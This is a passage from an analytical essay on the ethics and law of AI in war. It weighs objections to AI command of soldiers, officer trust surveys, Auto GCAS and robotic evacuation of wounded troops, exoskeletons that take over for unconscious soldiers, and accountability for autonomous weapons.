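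The deeper worry has a basis in Immanuel Kant's view that people have free will and that nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end. It is hard to see how software could show a soldier this kind of respect. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist.

This reply is only partly convincing. An officer who sends a soldier to hold a bridge uses her as a means, but he can also value her life for its own sake and refuse to throw it away. An officer who doesn't care is failing to do something software cannot do at all. The appeal to consent is also incomplete, because a conscript never consented and a volunteer who agreed to serve under officers has not clearly agreed to serve under a computer. The best defence of AI command is that the people who set it up can show soldiers respect by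 limiting the risks it may impose and switching it off when it breaks those limits. That defence depends on human commanders paying attention.

A second objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever they live under someone's arbitrary power, even if that person treats them kindly. Power is less arbitrary when those who hold it must give reasons and answer objections, and machines arguably cannot do this. Sparrow and Henschke again reply that soldiers already live under their superiors' arbitrary power.

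Armies give and demand more reasons than this reply suggests. Madison and colleagues describe two briefings that the US Army holds before an operation. In the confirmation briefing, subordinate commanders restate the mission and their superior's intent, and can raise doubts. In the back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out their tasks and what could go wrong, and the superior can change the plan. A language model can now produce a fluent explanation for almost any order, but to take part in such a briefing properly, an AI would have to give the considerations that actually led to the order and be able to change it in response to a good objection.

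The last objection is that being sent to die by a machine is an insult. Putting people under a machine's command seems to imply that machines are more important than people, or at least better. Sparrow and Henschke find this intuition hard to shake and do not claim to have refuted it. But if AI command halved a unit's deaths, its soldiers might feel more insulted by a general who refused it for the sake of their dignity.

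Some of the objections are also reasons to doubt that AI command would work. In a later podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint who, when asked what he is doing there, answers that a computer sent him. Sparrow thought this would make it harder to win over an occupied population. Henschke expected civilians to distrust an invading army that was following an AI's strategy, even if it obeyed every law of war. Sparrow had earlier asked why anyone would enlist to be "fodder for the machines", and warned that human generals might lose their skills if they never practised them. If the AI commander then began to lose, the army might have nobody competent to take over.

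He also pointed out that computers will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain a death to a grieving family. In the 2023 article, Sparrow and Henschke expected the law to assign blame to someone higher in the chain of command.

### Whether a ban on machine command implies a ban on machine killing

Sparrow and Henschke argue that if machines may not tell people what to do, it is hard to see how machines could be allowed to kill people. On this view, a country that wanted autonomous weapons but no AI officers would be inconsistent.

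Whether this follows depends on why one rejects machine command. One reason is that a machine should never decide whether a human being lives or dies. That reason applies to enemy soldiers as much as to one's own, so anyone who holds it should also oppose autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC already wants to prohibit those weapons, so it could accept this conclusion without changing its position.

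The republican objection is instead based on authority. An army claims authority over its own soldiers and can punish them for disobeying, so it owes them reasons. It claims no such authority over the enemy. A weapon such as a naval mine can kill sailors without exercising authority over them. Someone could therefore hold that a machine must never command a soldier and still think that it may sometimes fire on an enemy, although she would need a separate argument for the second belief. Sparrow and Henschke's claim holds for objections based on the value of human life, but not for those based on authority.

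Their challenge can also help test why military officers resist autonomy. In the 2023 debate, Scharre said that military professionals are among the most conservative people he has met on autonomy because they don't want to give up their own tasks, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes out of stubbornness. An officer who would let software kill but not command should be able to say whether he has a good reason or is being stubborn.

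### What officers think of AI

Surveys offer some evidence of how officers would respond to AI command. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. He randomly gave them descriptions of AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a baseline group read a description without these details. The officers then rated their trust and support from 1 to 5.

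Trust was lowest, at 18.8% below the baseline, when an AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and was 10.5% below when it made them under human oversight. Minotaur warfare, in which an AI makes battlefield decisions under machine oversight, received more support than the other three combinations, but officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they feel obliged to accept it because they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. The officers volunteered no general preference for human command in the fighting itself, although one would expect it from Scharre's idea of the centaur. They were a convenience sample, so their answers may not represent the US military.

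In a second experiment, also from October 2023, Lushenko looked more closely at what makes officers trust a system. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, nearly 100 officers each judged nine randomly generated descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 in fully autonomous systems and 0.68 in systems that shared control with a person. Trust rose to 0.70 for the most precise systems and fell to 0.47 for those that put the most civilians at risk. One officer wrote that he would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

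These results are at least as relevant to the battlefield as to the strategic decisions Lushenko applies them to, because the officers read about US Army forces using a new AI technology in a large war. Even fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that the scepticism Lushenko stresses was caution more than rejection. But an officer who trusts a system to perform as expected may still not agree to obey it or to put their own troops under it.

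In November 2023 Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 officer cadets across the United States. According to the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission. Sparrow warns that growing up with computers is no reason to defer to young people, since people who are used to a technology may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it.

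Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, in which support for building AI weapons rose to 53% when the question supposed that another country was developing them. In Lushenko's second experiment, officers' trust did not measurably differ by whether an adversary or an ally had adopted the technology. The two studies asked different questions, and people may support building AI weapons because a rival is building them without trusting the weapons any more.

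## The case for taking over only when a soldier cannot act

Most objections to AI command concern soldiers who are awake and could refuse an order. An unconscious soldier is not making a decision that a machine could override. If she will die where she is and a machine could move her, leaving her there does not protect her freedom.

Doctors reason in much the same way when they operate on an unconscious patient whose wishes they don't know. They assume she would want to live and do what serves her health. They may not test a drug on her that might help somebody else just because she cannot object. Likewise, the incapacity position can justify acts that serve the soldier herself, but not the use of her body for whatever else the army needs.

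### Aircraft that rescue their pilots

The best precedent is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, lose their sense of which way is up, or pass out when a hard turn drains the blood from their brains. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

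While the pilot flies, the software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 G) until it is clear of the ground.

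The system has to wait that long because pilots often fly low on purpose. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives two criteria for a "last second" recovery. The manoeuvre must use the strongest permissible pull, and its lowest point must just reach a safety margin above the ground. If *h*(*t*) is the predicted height above the ground during the recovery and *b* is the margin, the right moment to start is when

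min *h*(*t*) = *b*

Taking over earlier would interrupt a pilot who still had time to pull up, and taking over later would breach the safety margin. Waiting for the danger itself would be too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

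According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to act, takes over only if he does nothing, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. NASA says the system locks the pilot's controls during the manoeuvre, whereas Lockheed Martin mentions an override. The lock cannot be complete, because some pilots who woke during a recovery added to the system's pull with their own.

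One of them, a trainee from an allied country with the call sign Ocho, passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G over Arizona on 5 May 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. At the third call, the software rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Ocho told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, saw the ground and started to pull, but by then the recovery had already begun. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording.

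*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022) quotes the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety as saying that 15 people are alive because of it. His count is higher apparently because it includes three pilots of another fighter, the F-22. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one of those three cases. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alarm and the pilot pulled up himself, so the case is a success for advice rather than takeover.

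Auto GCAS never has to establish whether the pilot is unconscious. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports eight blackouts among Air Force pilots in fiscal 2020, only two of which triggered the system. It activates when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, which software can predict from speed, direction and a map. Pulling up is nearly always the right response, and the sky above is usually empty. A battlefield has no comparably clear trigger, and no single movement is almost always safe for a soldier. Auto GCAS therefore shows that a machine can take over from an incapacitated person and give control back, but it doesn't solve the hardest part of the soldier's case, which is deciding when to take over and what to do.

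### Rescuing the wounded on the ground

In Ukraine, drones attack both the wounded and the medics who come for them. *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, which retells a New York Times report, describes soldiers who wait several days for evacuation and sometimes die in the trenches or lose limbs that faster treatment would have saved. Ukrainian units have therefore begun to send unmanned vehicles to collect the wounded.

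In one rescue in the autumn of 2026, a wounded soldier needed more than a litre of blood, delivered by drone, before a robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground (Vivdych, 2026, *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*). *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the National Guard has received a car-sized, uncrewed robot that can evacuate three casualties at once.

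These journeys are slow and dangerous. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* describes a robot that got stuck in mud in an open field while carrying a casualty. A second robot pulled it free, and the operation took more than six hours. Russian forces also target the robots with drones and artillery, and Murdoch's (2026) *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports a rescue that needed four robots.

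People still make the decisions. An operator and a navigator ran the Kharkiv rescue under a squad leader, and the vast majority of robots on both sides are remote-controlled, according to *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026). Ukraine's experience is good evidence that machines can carry out a rescue, but it is little evidence about whether a machine should decide to attempt one. The robots also carry the casualty on a platform, so they don't have to balance a limp body on its feet.

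Whether a casualty can travel without a medic depends on the injury. *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine* cites a study that found many military casualties need no critical treatment during evacuation. But the soldier who needed a litre of blood before being moved shows why software should not always evacuate casualties immediately.

An unconscious soldier cannot climb onto a robot, so somebody has to lift her. *Evaluation of Litter Carriage Performance and Post-Carry Fatigue Effects* (Madison, Chambers and colleagues, 2022) reports that stretcher teams of two or four people can carry a patient only a few hundred metres over rough ground before they need a rest. In the hypothetical patrol, two of the other three soldiers would have to carry their comrade 300 metres while the third returned fire. A suit that could move her, even just the few steps to a waiting robot,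 would spare them much of the risk.

The US Army is developing a device with the more modest purpose of helping wounded soldiers walk to safety. U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *New Exoskeleton Designed to Facilitate the Self-Evacuation of Wounded Soldiers*, published in May 2026, describes the Intrepid Battlefield Exoskeleton (IBEX), a seven-pound folding frame that holds a broken lower leg still and carries the wearer's weight around the injury. The Army, Navy and Marines have tested it in the field, and the fifth prototype is not yet in production. IBEX has no motors and takes no control from the wearer. It only helps her move as she has already decided to, so it would be useless if she passed out.

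### Conditions for a defensible takeover

Supporters of the incapacity position need conditions that limit a takeover to rescue. The trigger should be narrow, the AI should act only to protect the soldier, she should get control back when she recovers, and she should have agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

A narrow rule would allow a takeover only when a soldier cannot act and would be in serious danger if nobody else did. The soldier in the open seems to meet both conditions, since she is unconscious and under fire. But software would have to infer this from her pulse, her posture and her failure to respond, and a soldier may lie still for good reasons. Oleksandr, the Ukrainian soldier in the New York Times story, was wounded when his group was about 300 metres from the nearest forest. The Russian drone pilot took him for dead and went after his comrades instead. Later, Oleksandr hid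 under his poncho whenever he heard a drone. A suit that mistook his stillness for unconsciousness and stood him up could have killed him. Since he was awake, he needed only advice, and a Ukrainian drone with a light and a loudspeaker played a message telling him which way to crawl.

Walking the unconscious soldier to cover can count as protective if the walk is less dangerous to her than staying put. It might not be if she has a spinal injury, or if the enemy has stopped shooting because she looks dead. The condition also excludes moving her for somebody else's benefit, such as to recover her radio or draw fire away from another unit. This is a reason to let software on her own suit control the rescue and to use the central AI, which also serves the rest of the force, only for information. Auto GCAS runs on the aircraft it protects, and Shapiro lists its requirements in order of priority: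 do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. A suit with the same priorities would leave a soldier where she was if moving her carried a serious risk of making her worse.

Returning control to a soldier on foot is harder than returning it to a pilot. An F-16 that has climbed clear of the ground stays airborne while its pilot recovers, but a soldier who wakes in mid-stride will fall if the suit lets go at once. If the suit keeps walking, it moves a conscious person regardless of what she wants. A sensible design would stop, lower her to the ground and then release her, and would do the same whenever she pushed against it. After a blast, she may be awake but confused for some time. The rule should then favour releasing her early, because once she can resist, she is beginning to have a will that the suit could override.

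If the soldier agrees beforehand, she has some say over what the suit does when she cannot act. Before the patrol, she could choose whether the suit may walk her at all, and whether it should keep her down when a drone is overhead. The pilots Thuloweit interviewed had been briefed on what Auto GCAS does, which is less than being asked for their agreement. But an engineer at the Safety Center told Cremedas that pilots had gone from resisting the system to accepting it, and that they now ask him when their own aircraft will get it. Soldiers might come to accept a rescue suit in the same way if it had a comparable record, although military discipline makes it hard to know how freely they would agree.

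A suit that keeps firing fails these conditions. Her unconsciousness is a reason to help her, but it is not evidence about whether the figure in front of her is an enemy. Shooting at that figure may kill someone, so it is not purely protective. The shots also cannot be undone when she wakes, even though the suit can return control of her arm. Finally, she can consent in advance to risks to her own body, but not on behalf of the people in front of the gun.

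The argument for rescue starts from the fact that the incapacitated soldier has made no decision. That fact counts against letting her suit shoot, because a killing requires someone to have decided that this target is lawful and worth the risk to others. A supporter of armed suits could reply that enemy soldiers may be advancing to kill her and that she would want to defend herself. She probably would, but she still has not made that decision about the target. If an officer at a screen makes it, the officer is operating a remote-controlled gun, which would work just as well on a tripod. Mounting the gun on a casualty gives enemy soldiers a reason to shoot at her, whether or not the law permits them to.

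### The problem of false alarms

Even a very accurate trigger would produce many mistakes if it ran constantly on a large force. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers wear suits that check their condition once a minute for ten hours. These numbers, like all the others in this calculation, are invented. The suits make

1,000 × 60 × 10 = 600,000 checks.

If a check on a healthy soldier gives a false alarm only once in 100,000 times, the suits will wrongly take over about six soldiers that day. If five soldiers really are incapacitated and the suits detect all five, there will be 11 takeovers, and six of them will be wrong. In general, with *N* checks, a false-alarm rate of *f* and *c* real casualties, the share of wrong takeovers is approximately

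*Nf* / (*Nf* + *c*)

The share of takeovers that are wrongful is high because almost every check is on a healthy soldier. On a day without casualties, every takeover would be wrongful. At one false alarm per million checks, the expected number of wrongful takeovers falls to 0.6 a day, or about 11% of all takeovers.

The system could require two alarms in a row to guard against errors, but the same loose sensor or soldier lying in ambush could cause both, since the checks are only a minute apart. Two errors together would be as rare as one in ten billion pairs of checks only if errors were independent. Waiting for the second check would also delay the response to a bleeding casualty by a minute.

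Asking the soldier would probably help more. The suit could vibrate and give her ten seconds to cancel with a small hand movement, much as Auto GCAS prompts the pilot before it acts. If nine in ten soldiers who were awake cancelled in time, the six wrongful takeovers would again fall to 0.6. A comrade or a medic watching her headset feed could then confirm the rescue, although a dead radio link or a squad under fire might rule that out.

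A wrongful takeover is also much worse for a soldier than for a pilot. The pilot loses a few seconds of flight, while the soldier may find herself standing up in view of the enemy. Yet even a pilot, in a study of trust in ground collision avoidance cited by Hobbs and Li, said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off. Before the Air Force adopted Auto GCAS, its testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. A comparable test of a suit would be hard to run because it would require people who were really unconscious.

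### Whether rescue would grow into combat

Critics of the incapacity position can accept a suit that only rescues people and still oppose building one, because they expect armies to use it for more than rescue. Once an army has bought suits that can move an unconscious soldier, a commander who is short of riflemen will want to use them for fighting too.

IBEX gives this worry some support, although it is only a leg brace. The U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command mainly presents it as a way for the injured to get themselves out, but also says the wearer can drop into a firing position and get up again. The command's senior scientist on the project looks forward to "more warfighters putting bullets downrange". C4ISRNET (2026) summarised the aim as keeping more soldiers firing until help arrives. A conscious soldier may well want to defend herself, so this aim is not sinister,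 but it shows how readily an army counts a medical device as a source of firepower.

Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project, modeled on Auto GCAS, to have AI steer fighters away from surface-to-air missiles. Dodging a missile would still protect the pilot and harm nobody directly. But it would extend automatic control from rare emergencies to combat, where the next request might be for software that shoots back at the launcher.

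The best reply is that engineers can build the limits into the hardware. A suit with motors at the hips, knees and ankles but none in the arms and fingers cannot raise a rifle or pull a trigger. Its designers could also leave out gun mounts and any cable between its computer and a weapon. An army could still add these later, but it would have to buy parts and refit every suit, which would take time and leave evidence that inspectors could find. If a limit existed only in software, an update could remove it overnight. Auto GCAS is a poor model here, because the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* describes it as a software update.

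Hardware limits work better against shooting than against misuse of the soldier's legs. The motors that walk her back to cover could also walk her forward to set off a mine or draw fire away from someone else, and leaving them out would prevent the rescue too. The only difference is the destination the software chooses, so an army that wanted soldiers to trust the suit would have to keep a record of every takeover and let outsiders inspect the software.

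## The case for a human decision over every use of force

People who worry about machines that select targets want a human to decide every use of force, whether the gun is on a robot, a ship or an unconscious soldier. A suit that can only walk its wearer to cover doesn't raise this worry, because it never selects a target.

Supporters of human control disagree about what counts as one decision. The strictest view requires a person to approve every shot. The ICRC, according to Al-Monitor (2026), wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot predict, but not all autonomous weapons. The proposals in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would still let a ship's gun shoot down missiles without an officer approving each shot, as long as no civilians were present and a sailor could intervene. Neither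 view would allow a suit to choose human targets by itself while its wearer was unconscious.

In its statement to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for assurances that only a human can change a weapon's targets or mission. A suit that began to fight because its wearer had passed out would seem to break this rule. The suit's defenders could answer that a human made the change in advance by choosing the setting. Much of the dispute is about whether a decision made in advance is good enough.

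### Legal judgement

The legal argument is that the law of war requires an attacker to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. On this view, a person must make these judgements for every attack because nobody can safely leave them to software.

Supporters defend the second premise in different ways. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) emphasises what machines do badly. It quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who thought robots were good at handling quantities but limited in making the qualitative assessments that decisions about human life often require. Human Rights Watch finds it implausible that software will ever make such assessments well enough. Better software would weaken this forecast.

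The ICRC's argument depends more on who has the legal duty. In its view, software may perform technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. The argument would still hold if software judged better than officers, because the law places its duties on people.

The ICRC says that when a machine picks the target, the commander must judge the attack beforehand. He has to assess every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks he can do this only under strict limits on targets, place and time. If he cannot understand or predict what the weapon will do, he is using it without knowing what it will hit.

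A commander might pass this test with a gun on a warship in an empty sea. He would find it much harder with a suit that starts shooting when its wearer passes out, because he cannot know beforehand whether or where that will happen. The wearer might collapse on a bare hillside or outside a school, depending partly on where the enemy chose to attack. The commander would have to judge in advance every shot the suit might fire from every point on her route.

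In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood objects that critics misread the law when they demand that the weapon itself tell soldiers from civilians. The person who fires a rifle has to make that distinction because the rifle cannot.

Wood's example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood thinks that if destroying the centre matters enough to make the bomb lawful, the drone must be lawful too. The duty to minimise civilian deaths would even oblige the commander to choose the drone, unless he needed it for another mission.

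One could object that the drone aims at the cleaner, while the bomb kills her only incidentally. Wood replies that software is not an agent and cannot attack anyone. The commander is the attacker, and he directs the attack at the command centre whichever weapon he uses.

The example shows that a weapon can be lawful even if it might mistake a civilian for a soldier. But the commander in the example has chosen a building, estimated how many civilians are inside and compared two weapons. A human has therefore judged this attack, and only the last step is automatic, whereas nobody has made such a judgement about the field where the soldier falls.

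Wood and the ICRC disagree more sharply about enemies who are wounded or surrendering. Peter Maurer, when he was president of the ICRC, asked how injured soldiers would be spared if nobody was there to recognise that they were out of the fight. Wood replies that the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise raised hands and dropped weapons. The law also protects anyone the attacker should recognise as incapacitated, which depends on what the attacker could reasonably find out. An infantryman clearing a trench must therefore look harder for wounded enemies than a pilot overhead.

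A suit has roughly an infantryman's view, so by Wood's reasoning an army that armed it would have to meet something close to an infantryman's standard. If an enemy soldier lay bleeding 20 metres away, the suit's unconscious wearer could not notice him. The software would have to recognise that he was wounded from his slumped posture and a rifle that might or might not be in reach.

### Dignity

If software learned to identify lawful targets without error, the objection that it judges badly would no longer apply, but Human Rights Watch holds that the objection from dignity would remain, according to Common Dreams. Under that objection, every person has a worth that anyone deciding to kill them must be able to understand, and software cannot understand what a death is. On this view, killing a person on software's decision is wrong even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person.

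Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms reduce people to data points. A weapon might search for a certain pattern of heat, weight or sound and fire at whatever matches it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of some 270 groups, calls this digital dehumanisation in *Targeting people* (2023).

One reply to the dignity argument is that bombs and mines understand nothing either. Defenders can answer that the pilot who drops a bomb has decided whom to kill. A mine is more like an autonomous weapon, since whoever lays it does not choose who steps on it. But someone who objects to autonomous weapons can consistently object to mines too, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. That ban gives the dignity argument only limited support, because the ICRC attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects.

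Artillery is a harder comparison. A gun crew shelling a trench 20 kilometres away never sees the people it kills and may know nothing about them except their coordinates. If this is compatible with their dignity, it must be because someone understood that people were in the trench and decided to kill them. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over the same trench also understands that people are there and decides to kill them.

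The objection from dignity is stronger when software picks individuals out of a mixed group, because no human decides that this particular person should die. An armed suit would select targets this way whenever civilians and fighters were both in view. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* likewise finds concerns about dignity most acute when a weapon targets humans directly.

If an accurate machine killed fewer civilians than frightened soldiers did, a ban based on dignity would mean accepting some additional deaths. Human Rights Watch avoids much of this difficulty by calling error-free machines extremely unlikely. But the difficulty would arise even if a machine only made fewer errors than soldiers, and people who rely on dignity would then have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to protect it.

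### Restraint

The argument from restraint starts from the fact that the law of war often allows soldiers to kill when they could refrain. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who could lawfully have shot an enemy but did not, because he was taking a bath or lighting a cigarette. Software would have fired as soon as its conditions were met. If such hesitation saves lives, taking the decision away from people removes a protection that the law does not provide.

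Human Rights Watch refers to a natural human inhibition against killing, and notes that the UN Human Rights Committee has expressed concern about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It concedes that the right to life does not require compassion, but thinks compassion makes people more likely to respect that right. Soldiers' restraint can also limit a government's use of force. An officer who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey him, unless he has weapons that can fire without anyone else's agreement.

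People also panic and take revenge, which is why Arkin expected robots to obey the law better. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police officers sometimes violate rights egregiously, but replies that people can also uphold others' rights and often do. This does not establish which happens more often. Researchers can survey soldiers about abuses, but it is harder to count the people soldiers have spared, because nobody has to report a decision not to fire.

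Even if Arkin is right about fear and anger, his argument supports letting software block a soldier's shot more than it supports letting software fire. Suppose that a soldier would wrongly shoot 5 out of 100 civilians who looked suspicious, and that the software would also wrongly shoot 5. These numbers are invented. If the gun fired only when both agreed, and their errors were unrelated, the share of civilians shot would fall to

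0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. The soldier would pay for this with some of her own safety. If she and the software each recognised 90% of real attackers, they would agree on only 81% of them. The benefit to civilians would also be smaller in practice, because poor light could make both of them mistake the same tool for a rifle.

Under this arrangement, a person can still refuse to use force, and the decision also involves a machine that doesn't feel rage. But when the soldier is unconscious, only a person elsewhere, such as an officer at a screen, could make the human part of the decision.

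### The responsibility gap

Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007), long before he wrote about AI command with Henschke. He argued that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes, and that nobody can fairly answer for a killing by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong. The lack of anyone who can fairly answer for a harm is called the responsibility gap.

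He defended the second premise by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and if it learns from experience, it may make choices they did not program. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. The machine did choose the target, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control completely but understand too little to bear full responsibility.

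One reply is that an officer is responsible whether or not he can predict what a weapon will do. If he can, its mistakes trace back to his decision to use it, which is Wood's view of most existing autonomous weapons. If he cannot, he is to blame for using it at all. This reply works well when the officer knows that he does not understand his weapon, but less well when thorough tests gave him good reason to trust it and it then failed in a way nobody foresaw.

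### A killing while the soldier is unconscious

Suppose the suit's gun fires while the soldier lies unconscious in the field, and kills a farmer whose spade the software misidentified as a rifle. The soldier's commander had switched on the armed setting that morning, but nobody approved the shot.

To convict someone of a killing, a court must generally find that she performed a voluntary act and had a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to kill. White (2008), in *Brave New World*, examined both requirements for weapons that a pilot would control with brain signals. He found that English-speaking countries and France both require a voluntary act. Islamic law treats a killing through an unconscious act as homicide by mistake and punishes it less severely than intentional murder.

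International law is less explicit. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains no general definition of a criminal act. White reports that its drafters left one out because they could not agree on when a failure to act should count as a crime. But the Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the unconscious soldier had neither. She should therefore be acquitted however the court rules on the voluntary act.

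Her case is clearer than those that worried White, because her brain contributed nothing to the shot. The pilots in his cases were awake, and their brains had at least begun to recognise the target when the weapon fired, though it may have fired before they were conscious of a decision.

A prosecutor could instead look at what she did before she passed out. A driver who knows he is prone to seizures may be guilty if he kills someone during one, because he chose to drive. If the soldier turned on the armed setting herself, knowing that it confused spades with rifles, she may have acted recklessly while she was still awake. If her commander ordered her to turn it on, she could argue that she was obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful. White notes that this defence is available before the International Criminal Court only if the order was not manifestly unlawful. In this case,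 the commander turned it on, so a prosecutor taking this approach would examine his conduct instead of hers.

### What the commander can answer for

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. The US Supreme Court upheld a version of it after the Second World War in the case of the Japanese general Yamashita, holding that commanders have a duty to take appropriate measures to control their troops. According to White, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required prosecutors to prove that the accused was a superior, that he knew or had information that should have made him suspect that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and that he failed to take appropriate measures to prevent them.

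Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander answers for other people's crimes. The suit's commander was the soldier's superior, but the soldier committed no crime because she did nothing, and software cannot commit one. The doctrine therefore does not apply. An army could avoid command responsibility in this way by replacing subordinates with machines, which cannot be guilty of a crime.

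White wanted to close this gap by extending the doctrine to people who approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes. The question is still open. In *Neurotechnology & the law*, Lloyd and Lambert (2026) count command responsibility and criminal liability among the difficult problems that military neurotechnology raises.

A court could also judge the commander for his own act of switching on the setting, and his guilt would then depend on what he knew. Devitt (2023) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a reckless person, who foresees a harm and does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent one, who fails to consider a probable harm. If the commander had read a test report about spades and sent the patrol through farmland anyway, he was reckless. If he had received the report but not read it, he was negligent. If the tests had revealed no such problem and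 he had kept the suit away from villages as far as he could, he may have done nothing wrong.

White found that international tribunals had accepted reckless disregard, but not ordinary negligence, as enough for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. White also found it unclear which standard the International Criminal Court would apply to wilful killing. The reckless commander might therefore face a war crimes trial, while the negligent one might face only discipline under his own army's rules.

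A human decision in advance can therefore make someone answerable, but only if it is informed. Devitt cites Miller's argument that commanders must understand their weapons' purpose, capabilities and limits, and must restrict where and for how long they use them. If an army never told its commanders about the suit's errors, they would be innocent because they didn't know.

### Developers and the state

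The developers would know the army's test data better than most commanders would. White argues that prosecutors should be able to charge designers and senior officials who had access to secret information about a weapon's accuracy. The Zyklon B case of 1946 is a precedent, in which a British military court convicted suppliers of poison gas because they knew it was being used to kill people.

Guilty knowledge of that kind would be unusual in a software company. A developer who hid the problem with spades from the army might be criminally liable, but one who reported it would have left the decision to the army. A careful engineer who makes an ordinary programming error commits no war crime. Human Rights Watch also expects legal obstacles to holding programmers and developers liable in civil courts. States may not want to prosecute useful engineers either. White recounts that Wernher von Braun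 escaped prosecution for his work on German V-2 missiles because the United States wanted him to build rockets.

The state is easier to hold responsible because nobody has to prove that it had a guilty mind. Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if it violates the Protocol. The state could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the unconscious soldier did not act, since other members of its forces bought, approved and switched on the suit. But a state cannot be imprisoned, and Human Rights Watch stresses that victims have a right to the prosecution of serious violations as well as to reparations. A payment to the farmer's family would provide only reparations, and the state may not owe the family any payment if the killing was a lawful accident.

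Whether it was an accident can look different from different levels. Suppose that the software takes one long-handled tool in 500 for a rifle, and that armed suits encounter 5,000 people carrying such tools during a war. The expected number of people they would wrongly identify is

5,000 / 500 = 10.

These numbers are again invented. If the suits fire each time, every death may look like bad luck to the commander on the spot, but an official with the test results could have predicted about ten deaths. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt draws on, calls deaths that result from an army's rules and procedures "systemic collateral damage" and argues that armies wrongly treat them as accidents. Devitt accepts her view that military organisations can bear moral responsibility, although some philosophers deny this because an organisation cannot feel guilt.

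Sparrow's gap is therefore smaller than it appears. Someone can answer for a known defect, an untested weapon or a reckless deployment. Only failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen remain, and ordinary weapons have those too. But international criminal law covers only part of what people can fairly answer for, because it assigns guilt to individuals and is poorly suited to a harm that many people each made slightly more likely.

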